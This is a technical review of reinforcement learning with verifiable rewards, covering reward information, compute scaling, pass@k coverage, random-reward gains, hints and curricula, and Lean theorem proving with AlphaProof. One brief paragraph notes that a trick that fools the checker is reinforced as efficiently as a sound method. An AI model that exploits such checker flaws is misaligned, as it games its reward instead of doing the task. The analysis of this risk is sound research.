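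The size of the first gain is uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists the untrained model's score as 88.2%, which would make the gain less than four points. Harder tests give firmer evidence: averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, training 196 numbers produced 87% of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion. Morris and colleagues limit their claim to mathematics, but *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the same compression to programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries.

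Thinking Machines had predicted something similar from the information argument. One of its runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, so the model had at most 320,000 bits to absorb. The smallest standard *adapter*, a set of extra parameters trained while the original model stays fixed, has about 3 million parameters for that model, and it performed as well as training the whole network. In supervised training, small adapters ran out of capacity and did worse than training the whole network.

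According to both the argument and the reply to it, then, the reward supplies few bits. Those bits are enough only if the model is already close to a good policy. For example, 5.3 million yes-or-no answers could not teach a model English. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge needed for GSM8K is already in the model and that training mainly changes its style, for instance by making its answers longer. Developers can bring a model closer to a good policy by pretraining it further on text that resembles the target task, so that some attempts succeed before reinforcement learning begins.

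A model's current score is an imperfect guide to how much it can improve with training. Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo-2 that both started at 3.5% accuracy, but in their best runs one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. They also replaced the checker with a coin toss, so the reward carried no information about which answers were correct. One version, taken shortly after the model began training on more specialised text, still gained an average of 26.8 points from a start of 13.5%. But four of its eight runs produced most of that gain, and other versions from the same stage had average changes as low as −11.8 points.

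A limit on the information in the reward thus doesn't limit how much the model can improve, since training can bring out abilities that the prompt alone also brings out. So a fast gain doesn't prove that the model learned from the reward. The version from the end of pretraining gives cleaner evidence that the model can learn from the reward, since it gained 79.5 points with correct rewards and only 4.3 with random ones.

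The case for a few well-aimed bits also depends on the checker rewarding the right thing. If a trick fools the checker, it correlates with reward just as a sound method does, and repeated sampling strengthens it just as efficiently. A 26-byte change to the model could presumably teach it the trick too.

Ord anticipates part of the reply, noting that success at a task is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment has little value. He guesses that the shortage of bits will limit the breadth of what a model learns. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, while reinforcement learning improves the skills that developers chose to reward.

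A graded score can provide more than one bit of information per attempt, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a stronger model grades every token of the learner's own attempts. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that a model trained this way reached 70% on the 2024 AIME in 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. The tenfold reduction in GPU-hours fits the information argument, but the method needs a teacher that is already good at the task.

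### What ten times more training buys

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) estimates how much compute improvement takes, using two charts of AIME accuracy that OpenAI published when it launched o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more *inference compute*, the computation a model uses to answer, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning compute. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore gave roughly half the gain of a tenfold increase in inference compute. At that rate, a gain that takes 100 times more inference compute would take about 10,000 times more training compute.

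The figure of 10,000 is rounded. The endpoints of the o1 chart imply a factor of about 4,000. A later chart covering o1 and its successor, o3, shows accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, which implies a factor of about 7,000. Ord also found that o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, matched o1's results with a third of the tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but that comparison is only suggestive because OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received.

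Tenfold increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training while reinforcement learning was a small part of it. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, as xAI indicated for its Grok 4 model in July 2025, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI objected that the estimate's slopes come from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. This is partly unfair, because Ord also reproduces a version with relative numbers, though OpenAI gave no absolute ones. A more serious objection is that the slope depends on the training algorithm. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, which used much less compute than OpenAI did, an improved recipe called ScaleRL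 had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Epoch AI agrees that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve, but estimates that the inference cost of a given capability falls five- to tenfold each year.

The curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted shows how sensitive Ord's figure is to the slope:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that delivers half of the total gain, and B is the steepness. Going from 20% to 80% of the total gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute. That is about 10,000 times for B = 0.3 and about 100 times for B = 0.6, so a recipe that doubled B would eliminate the disadvantage that Ord measured. Extra compute helps little when the pass rate is near the ceiling.

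The curve predicts results well for stable recipes. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely matched its results up to 100,000. The ceiling depends on details of the recipe. For example, computing the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%.

Reinforcement learning without a pretrained model can also scale predictably. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch in two video games and ranked them by Elo, the rating system used in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 240 points in one game and 224 in the other, enough for the stronger agent to outscore the weaker one about four times in five. The average game score was much harder to predict, and the researchers doubt that such laws hold in every environment.

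Language models also gain more from reinforcement learning when they are better pretrained. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on human chess games, then trained them on puzzles with a reward of 1 only if every move was right. Until the pass rate reached its ceiling, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it by a fixed amount, which was larger for models pretrained on more games. A model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. The amount of inference equivalent to a given amount of reinforcement learning therefore depends on the model's pretraining.

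## Mathematics answers: whether training reaches what the starting model could not

DeepSeek showed in 2025 that checking only the final answer can be enough to train a strong mathematical reasoner. Its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no worked solutions to imitate when it began reinforcement learning. After training, it solved 77.9% of the 2024 AIME problems in a single attempt (score listed in *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Training might have taught the model new mathematics or made it more reliable at mathematics it could already do.

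A few months later, Yue, Chen and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave trained models and their starting models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with a single attempt (pass@1), but as the number of attempts grew, the starting models caught up and often overtook them. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, notes that this held across training algorithms, model families and kinds of task. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training mostly helps a model find solutions it could already produce. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), Wu and colleagues likewise argued that training keeps a model within the answers its starting model can sample. Others disagreed; *ProRL* (2025), for example, reported that longer and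 more carefully controlled training does extend what a model can solve.

If Yue and colleagues are right, someone with a reliable checker and enough compute could skip the training and sample the starting model instead. More training of the same kind would also never enable the model to solve a problem that the starting model cannot.

### How pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls

Suppose a test has only two problems. Training makes the model much better at problem A and slightly worse at problem B, which it rarely solved even before training.

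| | Pass rate on A | Pass rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96.2% |
| After training | 90% | 0.05% | 45.0% | 56.0% |

The average pass@1 almost triples. But improving on A adds nothing to pass@256, because the model already needed far fewer than 256 attempts to succeed on it. On B, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 12%.

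Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, express this as a derivative. Raising a problem's pass rate p by a small amount raises its pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that amount. For k = 256, this factor is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is one in eight. Raising the pass rate of a problem already solved at least once in a group of eight attempts therefore adds almost nothing to pass@256, yet ordinary training uses most of its updates on such problems.

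This explains why pass@256 stops rising, but not why it falls. In the ideal case it would not fall. If training could take every possible answer into account, and a penalty held the policy near the starting model, then according to Zhou the new pass rate would be

p′ = p·e^β / (p·e^β + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the reward relative to the penalty. With β = 5, a pass rate of 1% would rise to 60%. No problem would get worse, and a problem with a pass rate of exactly zero would stay at zero, which is the leash in its simplest form.

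Real training samples only a few attempts at each problem. At a pass rate of 1%, most groups of eight contain no success, so the problem rarely produces an update that makes its correct answers more likely. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the same parameters and make the model's answers more alike. If this makes the correct approach even rarer, later groups will almost never contain it, and training cannot restore it.

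Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured the loss of variety by training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and comparing 16 answers per problem from before and after training. The answers began in 15.6 different ways on average before training and 3.2 after. The number of different final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0.

The effect on pass@256 is smaller than the two-problem example might suggest. The table combines Zhang and colleagues' results on 120 AIME problems with Zhou's results on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems.

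| Model and test | Stage | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Omni-MATH | Before | 10.2% | 39.2% | 69.1% |
| | After | 25.1% | 49.6% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME | Before | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| | After | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | Before | 19.8% | 38.6% | 68.3% |
| | After | 28.3% | 50.1% | 66.8% |

These are close to ties at 256 attempts. The 0.8-point fall on Omni-MATH is about as large as the spread between Zhou's three training runs, and the fall for Qwen3-4B is less than one problem. But in all three cases, a lead of 8 to 15 points at pass@1 has disappeared.

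Longer training did clearer harm. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 competition problems and tested it on two harder sets. Average pass@1 rose from 26.5% to 37.3% in the first five passes, but reached only 37.7% after 20. Average pass@256 fell from 79.7% to 75.2% after five passes and to 70.6% after 20. By the end, the model solved 64% of its training problems in at least seven attempts out of eight, so most of the later updates went to problems from which it had little left to learn.

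Much of this loss seems avoidable. For problems that the starting model failed in all eight attempts, Zhou removed the reward and only penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour. On Omni-MATH, pass@1 then reached 29.0% and pass@256 reached 73.0%, both better than with ordinary GRPO. These results are better evidence than Zhou's counts of problems lost in training, which conflict because they give about 201 lost overall but about 654 within a subset.

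### Problems that enter and leave the solvable set

Tang and colleagues trained a model with one trillion parameters and tracked its pass@1024 during early training. It rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They interpret this as a phase of discovery followed by a phase of sharpening, in which the model only becomes more reliable at what it can already solve.

The early rise counts against the claim that training never widens what a model can solve. But the model may not have discovered new mathematics. The starting model rarely wrote out its reasoning. Training rewarded a fixed answer format, and the researchers raised the length limit from 4,000 tokens to 64,000 during the run. Some of the newly solved problems may have needed only a method the model already knew, written out in full and in the required format.

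Tang and colleagues describe pretraining as a rigid upper bound and say that reinforcement learning cannot supply a proof technique missing from the pretraining text. They don't test this directly, but they show that the starting model matters a great deal. Under the same training, the trillion-parameter model reached 89.1% on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 steps, while a model a tenth of its size reached 71.7% after 5,200.

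Chen and colleagues followed individual problems instead. They used 976 problems from three tests that were not in the training data. The starting model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of them and solved the other 711 at least once. After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of the 265. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 of the 265 and no longer solved 152 of the 711.

Many of these changes could be luck. If a model solves a problem once in every 256 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts and a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. About 23% of such problems would seem to become solvable even if training had changed nothing.

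To test for this, Chen and colleagues pool the 256 attempts from before training with the 256 from after. If the pass rate has not changed and the pooled attempts contain c successes, the chance that all of them come from the later set is

C(256, c) / C(512, c)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. This is 50% for one success, 25% for two and 3.1% for five. Only three of the 70 newly solved problems had five or more successes, and only three of the 38 did. Among the 152 lost problems, 32 had at least five successes before training. The evidence that training lost solutions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it found new ones. Some of the gains are hard to dismiss, though, since 68 of the 265 problems were solvable at two or more consecutive checkpoints.

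In a second experiment, the same researchers trained the model only on problems where all eight of its attempts failed. GRPO would produce no update on these problems. Their version scores every wrong answer −1 without comparing it with the rest of the group, so each update makes the sampled wrong attempts less likely and spreads their probability over everything else the model might write. On both harder tests, pass@256 rose above the starting model's. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256.

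These updates used no correct answers, so the model improved its coverage just by moving away from its usual mistakes. The gain may still have come largely from problems that the model already solved on rare occasions, rather than from problems previously out of its reach. Eight failures are weak evidence that a problem was out of reach, because a problem with a pass@256 of 90% still has a 93% chance of no success in eight attempts.

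Chen and colleagues built this idea into a full training method, which concentrates on problems with few or no successes. Its pass@256 equalled or slightly exceeded the starting model's on three tests. On the 2025 AIME it was ten points higher, but that difference is three problems out of 30 in a single run. The method was also somewhat less accurate than GRPO on the first attempt. On one of the harder tests, its pass@1 was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

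### The few decisions that training changes

A small change in how a model works through a problem can determine whether it gets the right answer. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Base 16 attempts at the AIME problem about ordered pairs, whose answer is 117, and it failed every time. It could factor the equation and find both families of solutions, but it never checked whether they overlapped, and twice it answered 118. After GRPO training, the model was right 15 times out of 16.

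The researchers then had the two models write answers together as a hybrid. The starting model sampled each token as usual unless the two models' top-ranked tokens differed, in which case the hybrid used the trained model's. The hybrid solved the ordered-pairs problem 10 times out of 16. In one of these answers, after the text reached 51 + 67 = 118, the starting model's top-ranked token would have begun a new section, but the trained model's was "Wait". The starting model then wrote most of the check that found the double-counted pair (0, 0).

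Across all 120 AIME problems, the trained model supplied about 4% of the hybrid's tokens. The hybrid's pass@1 was 18.4%, compared with 10.0% for the starting model and 19.3% for the trained model. The hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). These are "a few decisions" only relative to the length of an answer, since 4% of an average answer is about 250 tokens.

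Some of the gain comes from the first word. The trained model nearly always begins with "Alright", and forcing the starting model to do the same raised its pass@1 to 13.2%. The trained model's later choices added another 5.2 points, and a fixed rule could not replace them. When the researchers forced the starting model to write "Wait" at places where the trained model often does, pass@1 fell to 4.5%. Writing "Wait" helps when there is something to check, but the rule inserted it even when there was not.

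If training only "sharpened" the starting model, making its most likely solutions even more likely, the same result should be possible without training. Power sampling tries to do this by choosing whole answers in proportion to a power of their probability. With the fourth power, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On MATH-500, which is easier than AIME, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the training gain for three models. On AIME, it did no better overall than always choosing the most likely token, partly because more of its responses ended in repetition or never reached a final answer.

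The reward therefore seems to add information about which choices lead to correct answers, and the starting model's confidence is a poor substitute for the reward. That confidence does indicate where the choices matter, since it was usually low at the points where training had changed the model's probabilities most, but resampling at those points did not help.

The hybrid also kept more of the starting model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the starting model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the starting model narrowly misses significance (95% interval: −0.3 to 10.7 points). Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer solved 61.5%, so the benefit came from combining them within an answer. Because the hybrid runs both models at every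 step, it is more useful as a diagnostic than as a way to solve problems.

Only the hybrid solved eight of the problems. It succeeded in 12 of 128 attempts, while neither model solved any of them in 16 attempts per problem. Zhang and colleagues do not count these problems as evidence that the hybrid goes beyond the trained model's reach. They had selected the problems because the hybrid solved them, so luck inflated its success count, a bias they warn about. With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid's pass rate on them dropped from 9.4% to 3.6%.

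### When every attempt fails

Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails, and such problems are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the problems in a popular training set with 32 attempts at each. They then collected problems that the model failed 128 times in a row, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. Ordinary training eventually earned some reward on about 6% of them.

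Standard ways to encourage exploration did not help much. A bonus for less predictable tokens made the model's writing increasingly random without helping it solve more problems, and looser limits on the size of updates had a similar effect. Rewarding pass@k instead of pass@1 made results worse. If no attempt succeeds, neither measure gives any reward, and when rare successes occur, the pass@k reward narrows the gap between right and wrong attempts.

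Adding easier problems did not solve this either. Qu and colleagues mixed 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first but levelled off lower than when it trained on them alone. They attribute this to interference, in which updates favour problems that already earn reward and hold back the others. In a smaller experiment with one hard problem and one easy one, an unrelated easy problem severely slowed learning on the hard one, while a closely related one interfered less. This fits the theoretical result on chain-following, where short chains help with long ones because both require the same step.

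The remedies that worked all used outside information. POPE gives the model the beginning of a correct solution, written by a person or taken from another reliable source. For each hard problem, the researchers look for the shortest beginning from which the model succeeds at least once. They train on equal numbers of problems with and without this help, and they train the model only on the continuation it writes, not on the supplied text.

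With 16 attempts per problem, the model trained with POPE solved 10% more of the hard training problems than the model trained the standard way. On recent competition problems, its best pass@1 was 58%, compared with 48% for the starting model.

Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with a hint still helps after the hint is removed because a reasoning model often restates and revisits earlier steps. It therefore practises from positions close to those it might reach unaided. Once it can finish from such a position, it only has to find its own way to one. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to the hint. With this instruction, the model solved more problems when given the hint but did worse without it, as their explanation predicts.

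Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, deal with the mismatch between hinted practice and unhinted use more directly. Their hints are also beginnings of solutions, or short suggestions about the problem. They multiply the advantage of each hinted attempt y by

ρ = π(y | problem) / π(y | problem and hint)

An answer that the model would have written without the hint has a ratio near 1 and keeps its full credit, while one that mostly copies the hint has a ratio near 0 and gets almost none. Suppose the model solves a problem 1% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time with one. The average ratio is then 0.01/0.50 = 0.02 for successes and 0.99/0.50 = 1.98 for failures.

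Before clipping and other practical adjustments, the corrected update equals, on average, the update for the problem without a hint. Hints make the estimate less noisy because successes appear often with small weights, instead of almost never with full weight. If the unaided pass rate is exactly zero, every hinted success has a weight of zero. The correction therefore makes it easier to learn from rare solutions, but it cannot give credit for a solution that the unaided model would never write.

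The method scored an average of 3.9 percentage points higher than GRPO across mathematics tests. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, hint methods without the correction did worse than plain GRPO, while the corrected version still did better than GRPO. Small models may be less able to apply what they learn from hinted problems to problems without hints.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, supplied complete solutions from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they had the learner attempt every training problem 256 times to find which ones it could barely solve and which it could not solve at all. They chose 20 problems near that boundary, trained the learner to imitate the teacher's solutions to them, and then ran GRPO on a range of problems suited to its current ability.

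Training with the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, across five models and three tests. Ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases across the five models, the starting model could not solve a test problem in 256 attempts. The curriculum made 226 of these solvable, but 38 cases that had been solvable no longer were, which left 350 unsolved.

This is the largest gain in coverage among these studies, but some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. One starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, yet it scored 15.2% at pass@1 on MATH500, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 49.8%. A problem with answer format or length could have produced such a score, and fixing that problem through training would look like a gain in reasoning. Cai and colleagues also changed the choice of problems when they added the teacher's solutions,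 so their comparison with ordinary training does not separate the two effects.

### Gains from random rewards

When Mao and colleagues rewarded answers by coin toss instead of checking them, one version of OLMo-2 still improved considerably. A reward unrelated to the answer should not push the parameters in any particular direction, because the average of ∇ log π over a model's own answers is zero, and multiplying it by an unrelated reward leaves it at zero. A consistent gain must therefore come from another part of the training method, such as the limits on update size, while a gain in a single run may come from chance. Either can move a model toward a way of writing that it learned in pretraining and that happens to score better.

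Part of any such gain may have little to do with mathematics. During Zhang and colleagues' training run, the share of attempts with no valid final answer fell from 41% to 3%. Such attempts earn no reward however good the reasoning is, so a model can score much higher just by learning to finish. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the text, the starting model's scores rose on every test. They suggest that this helps explain why very small or faulty reward signals can improve results, and they attribute part of the gain from short training runs to better presentation of answers.

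Researchers therefore have to show that the same training with random rewards produces a clearly smaller gain before they credit the outcome reward, as Mao and colleagues did for the most fully pretrained version of OLMo-2. The hybrid experiment raises a similar question about Qwen3-4B, because forcing a single opening word recovered 35% of the training gain, and a model might pick up that habit without learning which answers are correct. The trained model's later choices depend on the details of each problem, so random rewards would be much less likely to produce them.

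The same problem affects pass@256. A model that seldom finishes its answers will fail many problems even in 256 attempts, and teaching it to finish will make those problems look newly solvable. This could partly explain both the early rise in Ring-Zero and the large gains from the curriculum.

### What counts as out of reach

No experiment can show that a starting model could never have solved a problem, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, unless the sampling settings rule out unlikely tokens. If the model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, there is a 77% chance that 256 attempts will all fail. Whether such a problem counts as within the model's reach therefore depends on how many attempts the model gets.

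Yue and colleagues' more modest claim, that ordinary training mainly makes a model better at producing solutions it could already sample, is well supported. The trained models' lead disappears by 256 attempts in all three pairs in the table of pass@k results, and Chen and colleagues found a substantial loss after long training. Most of this evidence comes from models with four to eight billion parameters trained on a fixed set of mathematics problems.

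The stronger claim, that outcome rewards cannot take a model any further, has much less support. Pass@1024 rose early in the trillion-parameter run, and some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times remained solvable across several checkpoints. The base model barrier, a theorem about problems that the starting model almost never solves, describes a worst case in which learning on other problems does not help, but in practice it sometimes does. However, few of the individual gains are large enough to rule out luck, and no study shows that ordinary training keeps extending what a model can solve.

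Models make larger and more reliable progress on problems they initially could not solve when they receive hints or a teacher's solutions in addition to the reward. Some of the credit then belongs to whoever wrote the solutions, but the reward still helps the model learn to do unaided what it was shown in a few examples.

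## Formal proofs: an unlimited choice of steps with an exact check

A model rewarded for a correct final number can earn the reward with a lucky guess. In a *formal proof*, a computer program checks every step, so guessing the answer isn't enough. Most recent research uses Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs.

A Lean proof begins with a goal, the statement to be proved. A person or program enters a *tactic*, a command that carries out one step. Lean either reports an error or shows what remains to be proved. Some tactics split a goal into several, each of which needs its own proof. When no goals remain, a small program called the kernel checks the whole argument against the rules of logic. The outcome reward is 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and 0 otherwise.

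Lean has a limited number of named tactics, but a tactic can take any mathematical expression as an argument, so the number of possible steps is unlimited. One problem from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students, is to prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)·aᵃ·bᵇ·cᶜ·dᵈ is less than 1 when a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d are positive numbers that add up to 1. Google DeepMind's program AlphaProof found a two-step proof. The first step applies a standard inequality between two kinds of average, and the second calls an automatic procedure for inequalities and gives it four cubes to work with, such as (a − b)³. These cubes don't appear in the problem, and AlphaProof could have written any other expression instead.

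Lean's acceptance of a step conveys less than a click of the dial on the combination lock. A click means that the digit is right, whereas a step that Lean accepts is valid but may not bring the proof any closer to completion. A prover could establish that 1 + 1 = 2, then that 2 + 2 = 4, and continue like this forever without an error.

### How AlphaProof narrows the choice

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof as an agent modelled on AlphaZero. A neural network proposes steps, a tree search explores them, and the network learns from the proofs the search finds.

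The network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. DeepMind pretrained it on 300 billion tokens, then trained it on 300,000 steps from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of human-written mathematics. In the settings Hubert and colleagues published, the search samples six tactics at a time for a given position. It favours branches that the network scores as likely and promising, and it samples more tactics at positions it visits often.

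As a simplified example, suppose a proof needs ten steps and the network proposes a useful one 30% of the time at each position. A program that writes the whole proof in one go succeeds about once in 169,000 attempts. If it instead samples six candidate steps at each position, at least one is useful 88% of the time, and the resulting tree contains a complete proof about 29% of the time. But the tree has about 60 million ten-step paths. AlphaProof's searches during training started with 250 simulations and never used more than 16,000. Each simulation explores one path a little further, so AlphaProof also needs good estimates of which positions are worth pursuing.

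AlphaProof needed problems of every difficulty to get enough successes to learn from. People have written too few formal problems for this, so DeepMind trained a Gemini language model to translate ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. The model translated around one million problems, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), and produced about 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

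Many automatic translations are wrong, but they can still be useful for training. If a mistranslation makes a statement false, AlphaProof can try to disprove it, and a correct disproof is as good an example of valid reasoning as a proof. Half of AlphaProof's attempts during the main training run were attempts at disproof.

The training program also weighted the statements used for practice. Those classed as "interesting", presumably the ones that AlphaProof proved only some of the time, got full weight. Undecided statements got a tenth of that weight, reliably proved ones a thousandth, and disproved ones none. After each failure on a statement, the next search got 17% more simulations. Like the methods for avoiding uniform groups in GRPO, the weighting directs computation to problems with mixed results. The extra simulations also allow a longer search where there has been no success yet.

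Credit assignment is easier for formal proofs than for final answers to mathematics problems, because a verified proof cannot contain an invalid step. It can still contain useless steps, and an outcome reward reinforces those too. For example, AlphaProof's proof of an integral problem from the 2016 Putnam competition for undergraduates includes a needless separate case for there being no real numbers.

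### The 2024 Olympiad and practice on variants

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. A separate DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Neither system solved either combinatorics problem. Google DeepMind reports that one solution took minutes and others up to three days, while contestants had nine hours in total.

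The systems also had help before the proof search began. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. Several problems asked for an unknown answer, such as all pairs of numbers with some property, and a Lean statement has to include the answer before anyone can prove the statement. According to a passage from the Nature article, quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a forum thread started by Wieser (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers, which included the right one for every such problem. AlphaProof then had to find out which candidate it could prove.

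For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continued to learn during the contest, which DeepMind calls *test-time reinforcement learning*. The system generates up to millions of variants of the problem and trains on the ones it can prove or disprove until it can solve the original. Rute (2024), summarising an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, gives examples such as the same claim for even numbers only, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit.

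GRPO can't learn from a problem when every attempt at it fails. Training on variants of the problem deals with this, because attempts at some variants earn a reward, and a step that works on a variant may also work on the original. All the computation goes into a single problem, so the method makes sense only when solving that problem is worth that much computation.

Hubert and colleagues report how often AlphaProof solved past IMO problems with different amounts of computing time, measured in TPU-days. A TPU-day is one day of running a single TPU, Google's chip for neural networks.

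| Computing time per problem | Trained on variants | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | No | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | No | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | Yes | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | Yes | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The runs with variants had at least 100 times as much computing time as those without, so the gain could come partly from the extra time. An *ablation*, an experiment that removes one component and keeps everything else the same, would separate the two effects. AlphaProof did worst on combinatorics, solving only about a fifth of the problems even with 360,000 times as much computation. The checker is equally exact for all three subjects, so the difference must come from how hard it is to find the steps, or from how well the formal language and its library suit the subject. Nature Asia reports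 that the researchers acknowledge limitations on difficult problems outside competition mathematics.

*ProofEvolve* (2026) does include an ablation, though of a different system that improves its proofs by search without further training. The system has three operations: breaking a goal into smaller ones, repairing a failed step using Lean's error message, and reusing results already proved. With all three, it solved 32 of 60 olympiad-style problems on average over five runs. With the same model and computing budget, it solved 14 without reuse, 11 without breaking up goals and 9 without repair. The three losses add up to far more than 32 problems, so the operations must depend on each other. For example, a system that cannot break up a goal has fewer small results to reuse.

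### Rewards for individual steps

Lean's error messages can also serve as a training signal. In most reinforcement learning for provers, a proof that fails on its last line gets the same 0 as one that fails on its first. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, add a process reward from Lean, so they don't need human graders or a second model to judge the steps.

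Their program splits each attempted proof into tactics and finds the first one with an error. Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, valid tactics before the first error score −0.05, and everything from the error onward scores −0.1, because later steps build on a broken one. The program then subtracts the share of successful attempts in the group from each score and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only for the first token of each tactic, usually its name.

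Even when every attempt in a group fails, these scores produce an update. Valid tactics get −0.05 and faulty ones −0.1, so both become less likely, especially the faulty ones. If half the attempts succeed, tactics in successful proofs get +0.5, valid tactics in failed proofs −0.55 and faulty ones −0.6. Whether the whole proof succeeded then affects a tactic's score much more than whether the tactic was valid.

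The small negative score for valid steps avoids rewarding the model for padding its proofs with true but irrelevant steps, as a positive score would.

Kim and Yun trained STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter prover, on 10,000 examples. They tested it on MiniF2F, a set of mostly competition problems, and ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises.

| Training | MiniF2F, pass@64 | ProofNet, pass@32 | ProofNet, pass@64 |
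|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| Outcome reward only | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Step rewards only | 56.8% | 18.3% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |

Combining process and outcome rewards did best or nearly best throughout, but the differences are small. MiniF2F's test set has 244 problems, so the lead over outcome-only training is about three problems. On a second model, the combined rewards reached 57.8% on MiniF2F and 18.5% on ProofNet at pass@64, compared with 57.4% and 17.6% for outcome rewards alone. These gaps are far smaller than the exponential gap between process and outcome rewards in the theorems about combination locks. One reason is that Lean's step feedback identifies errors but not progress. The starting models could also already prove many of the problems, so they could earn outcome rewards from the start, unlike a learner that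 gets no signal until it finds the whole combination.

Training with step rewards alone barely improved results on MiniF2F and lowered pass@64 on ProofNet. It teaches a model to avoid errors but gives it little incentive to finish a proof.

Every proof that Lean accepts is correct, but in practice a correct proof can be rejected because it takes too long to check. The training program stopped any check that ran longer than 15 seconds and counted the attempt as a failure. Of the four limits tested, 5 seconds gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs often ran out of time. A limit of 30 seconds was sometimes worse than 10 or 15, perhaps because shorter limits favour concise proofs.

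### General-purpose models with a proof checker

AlphaProof was trained specifically to write Lean, but by late 2026 general-purpose language models were doing better with much simpler searches. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) runs such models in a loop without changing their parameters. The model edits a Lean file, receives the errors and remaining goals after each edit, and submits the proof when it appears complete. If a separate program rejects the proof, the model summarises its findings and continues from the current file.

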